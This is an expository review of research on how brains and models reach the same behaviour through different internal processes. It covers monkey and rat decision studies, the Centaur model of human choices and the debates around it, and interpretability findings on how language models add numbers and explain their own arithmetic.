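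The most useful measure was cross-condition generalisation. A decoder learns to tell "stay" from "shift" using some of the cues, and the researchers then test it on cues that it hasn't seen. A made-up example with two neurons shows why this differs from ordinary decoding. The numbers are firing rates in spikes per second, with neuron 1 first:

| Cue | Rule | Arrangement P | Arrangement Q |
|---|---|---|---|
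| Vertical rectangle | Stay | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Horizontal rectangle | Shift | 10, 20 | 10, 20 |
| Yellow square | Stay | 30, 10 | 30, 10 |
| Purple square | Shift | 30, 20 | 40, 10 |

A decoder trained only on the rectangles learns to answer "shift" when neuron 2 fires above 15. In arrangement P, this rule also works for the squares. In arrangement Q, the decoder labels both squares "stay" and gets half of them right, which is no better than guessing.

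Arrangement Q still contains the rule. A decoder trained on all four cues can add neuron 1's rate to three times neuron 2's rate and answer "shift" whenever the total is above 65. But the neurons encode the rule differently for rectangles and squares. Shape does generalise in arrangement Q, since a decoder trained to separate rectangles from squares on the "stay" cues also succeeds on the "shift" cues. Fascianelli and colleagues call a variable *abstract* when it generalises like this.

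Monkey 1's neurons resembled arrangement Q. In the last 300 milliseconds of the cue, shape generalised best, while the rule could be decoded but generalised no better than chance. In Monkey 2, the rule generalised best and shape did not generalise. A more sensitive analysis could still recover shape from Monkey 2's neurons, so both animals' neurons carried information about shape but arranged it differently. A decoder could also split the conditions in more ways with Monkey 1's activity than with Monkey 2's. The researchers suggest that this fits something like a lookup table, with a separate instruction for each picture.

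There are reasons to be cautious about the strategies themselves. Monkey 1's neurons did represent the rule in an abstract form after the cue had disappeared, so the difference between the animals is partly one of timing. The recordings also covered a wider area in Monkey 1, but comparing only the area recorded in both animals gave similar results.

### What the response times showed

The neural difference was so large that the researchers went back to the behaviour, where response times grouped the cues in the same way as neural activity did. Over 65 sessions, Monkey 1's average response time differed between rectangles and squares (p = 0.002 in the text, 0.02 in a caption), while the difference between "stay" and "shift" fell just short of significance (p = 0.05). Over 77 sessions, Monkey 2's response time differed between "stay" and "shift" (p = 10⁻¹⁰) but not between the shapes (p = 0.28).

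The evidence is much clearer for Monkey 2. For Monkey 1, the two p-values are too close to show convincingly that shape mattered and the rule did not. The effects were also small. A model that used the previous response, the shape, the rule and their combinations explained 12% of the variation in Monkey 1's response times and 18% in Monkey 2's.

Even so, there was a trace of the difference in the response times, and it could have been found from them alone. The task had eight conditions (four cues, each following a look to the left or right), which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. Testing all 35 splits on the response times would have produced some differences by chance, but the researchers could use the neural recordings to choose two splits to test.

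To see where such differences might come from, the researchers trained 80 recurrent neural networks on the task by reinforcement learning. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so it can carry information from one moment to the next. The networks had the same design, but each started with different random connection strengths and saw a different sequence of trials. Training stopped once a network answered at least 90% of its completed trials correctly.

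Networks that learned the task quickly tended to represent shape more strongly, like Monkey 1, while those that needed more training tended to represent the rule more strongly, like Monkey 2. Training length had a correlation of −0.48 with the advantage of shape over rule in generalisation. Response times followed the same pattern more weakly, with a correlation of 0.39. Monkey 2 had also needed longer training, because it tended to repeat its last response. This is consistent with the networks, but the researchers had no recordings from the training period, and two animals are too few to establish a link between training and strategy.

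The networks do show that the same accuracy on the same task can come from different internal arrangements. Wierda, Dora and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks*, also found varied strategies among 200 networks that started out differing only in their connections. But those networks also came to differ in accuracy and speed, so much of the variety was already visible in ordinary measures of performance.

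Fascianelli and colleagues propose introducing new pictures for the old rules as a more direct test of what the monkeys had learned. If Monkey 2 sorts cues by rule, it should learn the new pictures faster. Nobody ran that test on these animals, so "strategy" remains an interpretation of the neural patterns and response times.

### Rats that solved one task in several ways

*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studied more animals and started from a theory of how their solutions could differ. A rat hears 1.3 seconds of randomly timed sound pulses. Each pulse comes from the left or the right and has a high or low pitch. In some blocks of trials, the rat has to turn towards the side that played more pulses. In others, it has to turn right if most pulses were high and left if most were low, regardless of which side they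 came from. The correct turn for the same sounds can therefore be opposite in the two kinds of block.

Most rats learned the task in two to five months. The researchers tested 20 trained rats over more than 120,000 trials each, and all did well. They recorded 3,495 neurons in seven rats, from two regions at the front of the brain. Temporarily silencing one of these regions, the frontal orienting fields, made the three rats they tested less accurate, so the region contributes to the task.

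As a rat gathers evidence, its neural activity moves along a nearly straight line, with "go left" at one end and "go right" at the other, which Pagan and colleagues call the choice axis. Each pulse pushes the activity in some direction, which they write as a vector **i**. The activity then settles back onto the line, and a second vector, **s**, describes how the circuit converts the push into lasting movement along it. The lasting effect of the pulse is the dot product **s** · **i**.

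To do the task, a rat needs **s** · **i** to be larger when a pulse is relevant than when it is irrelevant. Treat both vectors as single numbers, and suppose their product has to be 1 for a relevant pulse and 0 for an irrelevant one. One brain could meet this requirement by keeping s at 1 and lowering i to 0 for irrelevant pulses, so that they arrive without any push. Another could keep i at 1 and lower s to 0 for irrelevant pulses, so that the push arrives but dies away in the circuit.

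In general, writing Δ for the relevant value minus the irrelevant one, and a bar for the average of the two:

Δ(**s** · **i**) = **s̄** · Δ**i** + Δ**s** · **ī**

The first term covers changes in the input, and the second covers changes in the circuit's own dynamics. The researchers split the input term again. A change along the choice axis separates relevant from irrelevant pulses immediately, whereas a change at right angles to the axis affects the choice only as the activity settles. That gives three basic solutions, and any network that solves the task uses some mixture of them. (The result assumes that activity near the line behaves roughly linearly and that the line points the same way in both kinds of block. The rats' data supported the second assumption.)

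An earlier study of monkeys doing a similar visual task had favoured the solution in which the circuit's dynamics change, partly because artificial networks trained on that task seemed to find it. When Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks, most ended up close to that solution. But the researchers also worked out how to build networks that used any mixture of solutions. All of these networks performed the task, and their activity looked much like the animals' when averaged in the usual way.

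Averaged neural recordings, like accuracy, were therefore consistent with every solution. The trained networks were misleading for a different reason, because ordinary training found only a small part of the range of possible solutions. Agreement between a trained network and an averaged brain recording was thus weak evidence of which solution the animal used.

Because the pulses were randomly timed, the researchers could measure how a single pulse's effect on the choice axis developed over time, and how that effect differed between relevant and irrelevant pulses. The difference appeared at once in some cases and built up gradually in others. This timing varied from rat to rat, and even between side and pitch in the same rat.

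This timing should affect the rat's choices. If the brain separates relevant from irrelevant pulses immediately, relevance should matter as much for a pulse at the end of the sound as for one at the start. If the separation builds up gradually, the brain has too little time to separate pulses that arrive just before the decision, so late irrelevant pulses should influence the rat almost as much as late relevant ones.

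Pagan and colleagues estimated how much pulses at each moment affected the choices of 18 rats, and again found wide variation. In the seven rats with neural recordings, the behavioural and neural measures had a correlation of −0.73. They used pulses from the first half of the sound for the neural measure and from the second half for the behavioural measure, so that shared data could not produce the correlation. The theory predicts a negative correlation because, if a neural difference grows after each pulse, the behavioural difference shrinks towards the end of the sound.

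The overall correlation is based on only 14 points (two features for each of seven rats), and the separate correlations for side and pitch were weaker evidence (both −0.71, p < 0.1). But the researchers predicted the relationship before they looked for it, so it is stronger evidence than the pattern in the two monkeys' response times.

### Coarse and fine measures of behaviour

Accuracy did not distinguish the strategies in the monkeys or the rats, but more detailed records of the same behaviour carried signs of the difference. These cases therefore don't show that behaviour in general is uninformative. Other work on learning tasks has also drawn more information from detailed behavioural records. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2020) found that people's mouse movements revealed knowledge of a task's structure that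 their choices did not. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates* (Shahar, Hauser and colleagues, 2019) added response times to the analysis of two-step choices to estimate people's strategies more reliably.

A dataset that lists only the option each person picked lacks some of this evidence, which limits what AI models trained on those choices can learn. For example, a network trained to reproduce the two monkeys' choices would have almost no information showing that the monkeys differed. Adding response times would give it a faint signal of the difference, but it could match that signal without grouping the cues as either monkey did.

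Finer analysis of the rats' choices can indicate how much they rely on the immediate solution, but it can't distinguish the two gradual ones, in which either the input changes at right angles to the choice axis or the circuit's dynamics change. The neural measure that Pagan and colleagues compared with those choices can't either. Distinguishing them would require estimating **s** in each kind of block, and the researchers could not observe **s** directly, even with electrodes in the brain.

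## Centaur, a language model trained on ten million human choices

Researchers wrote each program for the two-step task to explain one experiment. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, a single model intended to predict people's choices in any experiment that can be described in words. They did not train it on brain recordings, so it gives an idea of how much a model can learn about human thinking from choices.

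### How the researchers built it

Their dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making. The researchers rewrote every experiment as text by hand. Each document contains one person's whole session, starting with the instructions and followed by a record of each trial. In a gambling task with four options, for example, each line gives the button the person pressed and the points they received.

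Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters alone and added small trainable parts called low-rank adapters. A layer of the network normally multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers, W. With an adapter, the layer computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where L₁ has only eight columns, L₂ has only eight rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together contain about 131,000. Across the whole model, the adapters added 0.15% to the number of parameters.

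The researchers then fine-tuned the adapters with the usual next-token score, but counted errors only on the tokens that recorded a human response. Training made one pass through the data and took about five days on a single graphics processor. As in any imitation training, the score doesn't measure whether the model reaches a choice the way the person did.

### Predictions for new people and new tasks

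Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models that psychologists use for particular tasks. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The figures are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
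| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur gave the option the person chose a probability of 64% on average (a geometric average, e^−0.44 = 0.64). The equivalent figures are 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the specialist model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model.

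The comparison is slightly unfair to the cognitive models. Each had to use the same parameters, such as the learning rate, for everybody. Centaur's input contains everything the person has done so far in the session, so its predictions can adjust to someone who learns slowly or likes to repeat a choice.

The new tasks differed from the training data to varying degrees. Psych-101 includes the two-step task with a story about spaceships, and the researchers tested Centaur on a version with magic carpets. The gambling task adds a third option to a two-option task in Psych-101. The cognitive model scores 0.98 on it, not much better than the 1.10 expected from guessing, because its parameters came from the two-option version. The logical reasoning task has no counterpart in Psych-101, because the researchers deliberately left such tasks out.

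Predicting someone's next choice is easier when the text contains all their real earlier ones. In a harder test, the researchers fed Centaur's own choices back into it, so that it produced a whole session by itself. On the two-option gambling task, it scored 54.1 on average, against 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. On the two-step task, some of its sessions looked like pure habit, some like pure planning, and some like a mixture, as human sessions do. This match does not prove that Centaur plans, because Akam and colleagues showed that strategies that never look ahead can also produce the planner's pattern.

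In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur again on Psych-201, a larger collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. On tasks outside its training set, Centaur predicted people's responses better than the model it was built on, with an average effect size of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10).

The same study also found that further training language models to follow instructions or reason correctly made them worse at predicting people, across three model families. The effects were small (0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following and 0.14 for reasoning), but they were larger in newer generations of the one family that the researchers followed over time. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite human biases that a model has learned from text.

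### Response times and brain activity

Choices are not the only evidence that Centaur resembles people. According to Hick's law, people take longer to respond when a choice is more uncertain. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. Two equally likely options give an entropy of 0.69, while a 90/10 split gives 0.33. Binz and colleagues calculated the entropy of Centaur's predictions and used it to predict nearly four million human response times. Their regression explained 87% of the variation, compared with 77% when they used the cognitive models' entropies and 75% with Llama's. (These percentages include variation that the regression assigns to differences between groups, so the gaps between them are more informative than the 87% itself.)

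Da Pelo and colleagues object that the entropy is calculated entirely from Centaur's choice probabilities, so it adds no information to them. The result does suggest that those probabilities reflect how uncertain people were. But it doesn't show that Centaur's processing unfolds over time as a person's does, because the time it takes to compute a prediction depends on the hardware, not on how hard a person finds the trial.

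The researchers fitted encoding models to fMRI scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. Feher da Silva, Hare and colleagues had used the same scans to question earlier reports about the striatum. Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's in every layer tested, with a peak correlation of about 0.37. In a separate dataset of five people reading short sentences, the gain over Llama was only 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and no single layer showed a significant gain.

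Fine-tuning on choices moved the model's activity slightly closer to the brain's, more clearly for a decision task than for reading. Part of this may come from the task itself, since both the person and the model have to register which option came up and whether it led to a reward.

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show how easy such results are to get. They asked general-purpose language models that had not been trained on Psych-101 to write activity levels for 14 brain regions after each decision. The answers correlated with real scans at 0.86 to 0.93 on average. However, the instructions included an example brain pattern. If some regions are nearly always more active than others in this task, a model can get a high correlation by repeating the example.

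These figures also measure something different from Centaur's 0.37. Da Pelo and colleagues compared the regions with one another at each decision, while Binz and colleagues tested whether Centaur could predict how activity in each region varied during the task. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their test gives good reason to be cautious about correlations across regions, but it doesn't show that Centaur's result is equally easy to reproduce.

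Their behavioural comparison has a similar weakness. Five general-purpose models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on the two-step task, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But these models had access to which options would be rewarded on the current trial, which participants couldn't know when they chose. When the researchers withheld this information from two models, their scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that ordinary language models can match Centaur without its training.

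### The argument over shortcuts

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. For example, if someone has pressed the left button on eight of the last ten trials, an observer can sensibly predict "left" for the next one without knowing what the buttons do. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could beat the cognitive models even when the text described no task. When they removed the record of earlier choices, Centaur did worse than those models on other tasks.

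Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They deleted the instructions in one condition, replaced them with an order always to output the letter J in another, and kept only the sequence of choices in a third. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two of the four when it had only the choices. But it did significantly better with the original text than in any altered condition. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

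The false-instruction condition is hard to interpret because the text after the instruction shows a participant who often presses other keys, and Centaur was trained to predict what participants do. A person asked to predict the next key would probably ignore the instruction too.

Past choices can also carry information about the task. Someone who keeps choosing the third slot machine has probably found that it pays well. A model can use that record to make a good prediction without representing how the person found out.

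In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested the shortcut argument on many more experiments. Instead of Centaur, they used 14 smaller models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on Psych-101. They then removed parts of the text from 27 experiments and tested how well eight of these models could still predict choices. In one condition, they replaced the details of what people saw and earned with vague phrases, such as "some points" for a number of points, but left the layout of each trial unchanged.

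They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − score on altered text) / (ln k − score on full text)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for guessing. With two options, guessing scores 0.693. If a model scores 0.493 on the full text and 0.525 after an alteration, its advantage over guessing falls from 0.200 to 0.168, so R is 0.168/0.200, or 0.84.

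That was also the average R when they removed the instructions. When they masked the details of stimuli and outcomes, R fell to −0.12, and when they left little but the choices, it fell to −0.26. These models evidently depend on what participants saw and earned. Xie and Zhu's result held for the two tasks that both studies used, but not for the average across all 27.

A negative R means the models did worse than guessing. Losing information should at worst reduce a well-calibrated model to guessing, so some of the drop probably happened because the masked text was unlike anything in training. The experiment shows the models use the content of the trials, but it may understate how much past choices alone could predict.

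Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, the trials are independent, and shuffling barely changed the predictions. In a task where each offer depends on the person's previous answer, shuffling changed them considerably. A model that applied one crude rule about recent choices to every experiment would be unlikely to produce both results.

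Together, these results make it unlikely that models trained like Centaur predict mainly from choice patterns in most experiments. But a model can use the same information as a person and process it differently, as the two adding machines did.

### Behaviour that no person could produce

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, looked for conditions in which Centaur and people would behave differently. Psych-101 includes a memory test in which people repeat lists of digits, and Centaur predicts their accuracy well. People can usually repeat about seven digits. Bowers (2025) reported in a series of posts that Centaur, when given longer lists, sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. In a reaction-time task, it also gave accurate responses in one millisecond when asked to, far faster than any person could.

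We learn more about the process from these tests than from another good score on typical sessions. Llama can copy long passages of text, and nothing in the fine-tuning would remove that ability for lists longer than any participant saw. Centaur can learn how often people fail on lists of ordinary length without having a limited memory. A model with a limited memory would fail at 256 digits even without training on anyone's attempt. Three-digit numbers let us tell the adding machines apart for the same reason.

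The better-than-baseline predictions on new tasks in Psych-201 are the closest thing to a reply from the Centaur team. They are evidence against the claim that Centaur only works on experiments it has seen. But the 2026 paper's main text does not discuss the digit lists, the one-millisecond responses or the altered instructions. Its new tasks also come from studies that people completed, so they are unlikely to include conditions as extreme as lists of 256 digits.

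Bowers also objects, more generally, that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news article by O'Grady (2025), reports a comparison with an analogue and a digital clock, which can show the same time but work differently.

### What a theory rules out

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur is too flexible to be a theory of the mind. A serious theory of memory rules out memories becoming easier to recall over time, or people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Llama would probably learn these patterns as readily as the real ones if it were fine-tuned on invented data that contained them. Centaur's success on real data therefore doesn't explain why people show the real patterns rather than the invented ones.

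They also point out that Centaur and the participants did different experiments. People saw shapes and lights and responded under time pressure, whereas Centaur received a written account. Nobody has tested whether people behave the same way when given the written versions.

The group (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) takes this further with a thought experiment in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*. They imagine a demon that can describe any task perfectly, including the procedure an agent uses to do it. The demon compares all 12,720 pairs of the 160 experiments in Psych-101 and finds that Centaur does the same task in every experiment, which is to take the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and predict how it continues.

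This conclusion depends on how finely the demon describes the procedure. "Predict the next token" covers everything a language model does, just as "turn sensations into movements" covers a great deal of what a person does. A more detailed description might show that Centaur goes through different steps when predicting a gambler than when predicting someone memorising a list, but nobody can tell from its outputs alone whether it does.

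Da Pelo and colleagues' rating of Centaur has the same problem. They scored it on four requirements drawn from theories of how people do the two-step task, and it met one. It failed on planning because they found no explicit mechanism in its design that combines the chance of reaching each screen with that screen's value. But a network can learn to do something like this without a designer adding a separate part for it. Binz and colleagues suggest studying Centaur's internal activity in future work, using tools that split it into more interpretable pieces.

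### Using Centaur to improve a theory

Binz and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a finished theory. They also defend a more modest use for it, which is finding where a simpler theory goes wrong. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths introduced this method, called scientific regret minimisation, in 2020. A researcher looks for responses that a flexible model predicts well and a simple theory predicts badly. If the flexible model can predict them, they are not just noise, so the simple theory is missing something.

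This method used to require a very large dataset for each experiment to train the flexible model. Centaur is already trained, so Binz and colleagues could try the method on an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. People chose between two products after seeing which ones each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated positively.

The researchers first asked a version of DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. It proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. They turned this into a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

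AIC = 2 × (number of adjustable parameters) − 2 × ln(probability the model gives to the choices)

Lower scores are better, and each extra parameter adds two points. The rule scored 181.7, better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur's 72.5.

Next, the researchers examined the ten responses on which Centaur had the largest advantage. In each case, the person had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, but a more reliable expert had liked it. The either-or rule could not produce this, so they replaced it with a weighted average:

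product's score = σ × (expert-ranking score) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

The expert-ranking score adds 1 for a positive rating from the best expert, 0.5 for the second, 0.25 for the third and 0.125 for the fourth. The parameter σ sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the two least reliable experts like product B. The old rule favours B by two ratings to one. With σ at 0.7, the new rule gives:

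A = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1

B = 0.7 × 0.375 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8625

A second parameter, β, controls how consistently people choose the higher score. If β is 5, the old rule gives A a probability of 0.7%, and the new one gives it 67%. Each person who chooses A adds about 10 points to the old rule's AIC but less than 1 to the new rule's, so a few such responses can make a large difference.

The new model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and anyone can read it. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two simple rules, whereas the best-fitting of the original models added up the ratings with a fixed weight for each expert.

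However, a mixture of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With σ at 0.7, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as someone who gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.65, 0.475 and 0.3875. The version of the weighted strategy that lost the comparison had fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The data therefore count against those particular weights, but they can't show whether people mix two rules or use one rule with different weights. This is Anderson's problem again, although Centaur did help the researchers find a much better description of the choices.

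Oh and Gobet recommend a similar role for their own models, as estimates of the noise ceiling, which here depends on how inconsistent people's choices are. A theory that falls well short of that ceiling leaves something unexplained. They add that such an estimate is trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment the model was trained on.

### Smaller models

Centaur's size matters little for familiar experiments. The eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on new participants. Their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur scored 0.524 on the same tasks, though similar average scores do not mean that the models make identical predictions. On 18 experiments from outside the training data, the scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did clearly better. Fit to familiar experiments is therefore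 a poor guide even to how a model will behave on new ones.

A 600-million-parameter model is still far too large to understand by reading its parameters. Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar (2025) used recurrent networks with only one to four units, which they fitted to the choices of individual animals and people in reward-learning tasks. The networks often predicted these choices better than standard cognitive models did. Ji-An and Mattar are also among Centaur's authors.

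A network with one unit has a single number as its internal state, so a researcher can draw a complete chart of how it works. The chart shows the next state for every current state, with one line for each possible event. If the network has learned to track the value of an option as the simple habit learner did, moving halfway towards each result, the chart has two straight lines:

after a win: next value = 0.5 × current value + 0.5

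after a loss: next value = 0.5 × current value

If the line for losses is steeper, the network changes less after a loss than after a win. A curved line means the size of the change depends on the current value in a way that the simple learner doesn't allow. Researchers can find such patterns without thinking of them in advance, whereas they had to think of the strategies they compared in the two-step task beforehand.

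The chart describes the network completely, but it is only a hypothesis about the animal, and a network with so few units can represent only fairly simple strategies. Unlike with Centaur, researchers can see exactly what the hypothesis is and design an experiment to test it. Researchers can also get a readable model by having a language model write the theory as computer code. Oh and Gobet report that Rmus and colleagues did this, and that the resulting programs predicted behaviour as well as Centaur or better.

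Mistakes provide the best evidence here that behaviour can reveal something about process. In *Setting Up for Failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) studied a memory task in which a monkey sees two coloured squares, waits, and then gets a cue showing which colour to report. On roughly 10% of trials, the monkeys reported the colour of the wrong square, which psychologists call a swap error.

The researchers trained some recurrent networks to answer correctly and others to make swap errors about as often as the monkeys do. They then compared the networks with recordings from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. Before the cue, the neural patterns for the two squares' colours lay in two perpendicular planes. Once the cue appeared, the planes rotated to become parallel. The networks reproduced this sharp and lasting change only if their otherwise identical training included swap errors.

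Matching the monkeys' mistakes therefore made the networks more like the monkeys' brains, although training used no brain data. The researchers used synthetic training examples, because real experiments yield too few trials, and set the pattern of errors by hand to resemble published findings. They also built the networks from units that combine inputs through branching structures like those of real neurons. This design ruled out many possible processes before training began, whereas Centaur's creators used Llama's design unchanged.

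## How language models add numbers, and how they say they do

Researchers can record all the activity inside a language model while it works out an answer, and change any part of it to see what happens. Nobody can do this with a human brain. Addition is a convenient test because most people know the steps of the school method, and researchers can check whether a model follows them.

### Tracing 36 + 59

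In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the sum 36 + 59, and it answered 95 without writing out any steps.

The model calculated the sum along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the total. Components that respond to numbers of roughly the right size activated one for totals near 92. The other path found the last digit. Components for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activated one for "6 plus 9", which activated one for totals ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

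The school method finds the 5 in much the same way, from the memorised fact that 6 and 9 make 15, but it then carries the 1 into the tens column. The traced paths include no such step, and none is needed because the estimate already covers the tens.

This is an unusual way to add, but it can be perfectly accurate. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true total picks out the right one. An estimate of 89 would be too far off, because 85 is then closer than 95. (The real model is less tidy than this. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a third path of intermediate precision.)

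Some of the steps come from the way the network is built. A component adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one component had to detect "the sum is 5" directly from two digits. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four digits. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, such as "6 plus 9".

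The same components also work outside arithmetic. The one for "6 plus 9" became active when the model read a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this component with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's predicted year changed to 1998.

### How the researchers did it

Claude is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and layers of artificial neurons process the information at each token. Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret. On average, about 235 features are active at each token. To see what a feature does when Claude adds, they plotted its activity for all 10,000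 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

They then drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the answer. Because the graph describes the substitute network, they tested it by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself, much as one might force the column adder's carry to 0. When they suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, the answer changed from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for size disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

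By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have changed the answer's last digit to 2, the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph was therefore better at predicting which digit would change than what the new digit would be.

The substitute network is also an imperfect copy. Its reconstruction of the neurons' output had an error of about 22%, and the researchers corrected for this with terms that nobody can interpret. They did not replace the attention layers, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. They also grouped and labelled the features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so addition may be an unusually clear case.

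### The explanation the model gave

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so Claude had described a correct way to add 36 and 59, but not the way it had just used.

Training on human text could easily produce this mismatch. The web has plenty of sums with answers and lessons on carrying, but far less about how people add in their heads. To add 36 + 59, for example, someone might add 60 and take away 1. Because training scores each token separately, a network can get better at predicting "95" through any calculation that makes 95 likely, and at predicting "carried the 1" by imitating the lessons. The score does not depend on whether the explanation matches the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest a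 similar explanation, though they studied only the finished model, not how the two abilities developed.

The model gave the same answer and explanation that people give, but it didn't use the process it described. However, the study compares the model with the school method, not with recordings of people adding. Adults also use estimates and memorised facts when they add in their heads, so we can't tell from the study how much the model's process differs from theirs.

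People can be wrong about their own thinking too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the process behind a judgement, so they offer a reason that seems plausible in their culture.

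That is quite close to what Claude did, though people who deliberately add in columns can usually describe the steps. Because people can be wrong about their own thinking, some of the explanations in the training text are wrong about how their writers thought, and a model that imitates them well will learn those mistakes.

Models may be able to report some of their internal steps and not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) looks for patterns of internal activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. These patterns can affect the model's reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8. After the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6.

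They also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order as the calculation passed through the network. A person would write down these same steps, but the model wrote none of them. In other tasks, however, swapping the patterns for small numbers often did not change the answer. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the part it can report on, or that their tool may miss the relevant patterns. If the first suggestion is right, a model might be able to report that it reached 21 but not how it added 4 and 17.

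### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, which got between 77% and 98% of the 10,000 two-number sums right. Much of a model's activity for a number a fitted a combination of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

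The first is a position on a line. Each cosine and sine pair is a position on a circle, which makes one full turn each time the number increases by T. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

A model could add two numbers by adding their angles. On the circle with T = 10, each step is 36°, so the number 36 is at 216° (six steps, ignoring full turns) and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, a full turn plus five steps (180°), so the answer ends in 5. On the circle with T = 100, each step is 3.6°, so 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These add up to 342°, the position of 95.

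The circle with T = 100 gives each whole number from 0 to 99 its own position, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circle with T = 10 puts them 36° apart. Together, the circles give a number's rough size and exact last digit, much like the two paths in Claude. Ameisen and colleagues note this similarity, but add that some of the features they found, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit on circles.

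To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the activity for the new number with the helix's approximation of the activity for the original number. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, this moved the answer towards the original total. At the most effective layer, the helix had about 86% of the effect of copying all the activity for the original number.

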